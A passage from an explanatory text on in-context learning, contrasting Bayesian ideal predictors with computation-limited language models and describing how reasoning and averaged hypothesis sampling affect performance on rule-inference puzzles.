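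The puzzles still contain only a few examples each, so the improvement came from the models. A high score also shows that those examples are enough to identify nearly all the rules, at least for a solver whose sense of a natural rule is close to the designers'. The prompts therefore contained enough information to solve most of the puzzles o3 got wrong. It may have given the right rules too little prior probability, failed to find them, or applied them badly.

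A demonstration in such a puzzle is very strong evidence because an output grid can have hundreds of cells, and a candidate rule that gets even one of them wrong is excluded. Bayes' rule describes how to weigh the candidates but not how to find them. The ideal predictor in the theories compares all possible tasks without any limit on computation, while a real model's computation is limited.

A model that answers immediately must find the rule within its network's fixed number of layers. A reasoning model can write down a candidate rule, apply it to the first pair of grids, find a mismatch, revise the rule and check it against the other pairs. Each token it writes takes another pass through the network, and later passes can use what it has already written. Long reasoning is not enough by itself, since o3 was also a reasoning model.

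This process lies outside the theories of Xie, Jiang, Jiao and their colleagues, which concern the probability of an answer directly after the prompt. Their bounds apply to the number of examples and don't account for computation. The limit set by the information in the prompt still applies. An ideal predictor would gain nothing from reasoning, because everything in its notes would already follow from the prompt and its prior. So when notes improve a model's answers, its immediate answers were not ideal. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 got nearly the full benefit of a precise description only with reasoning.

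Gagnon and colleagues used a simpler form of extra computation at answer time. One network drew several guesses about which process had generated a sequence, another predicted the next token under each guess, and the researchers averaged these predictions. For a small transformer with 1.1 million weights, averaging brought the predictions closer to the ideal, and drawing more guesses improved them further. For their largest transformer, the averaged predictions were worse than the ordinary ones, regardless of the number of guesses.
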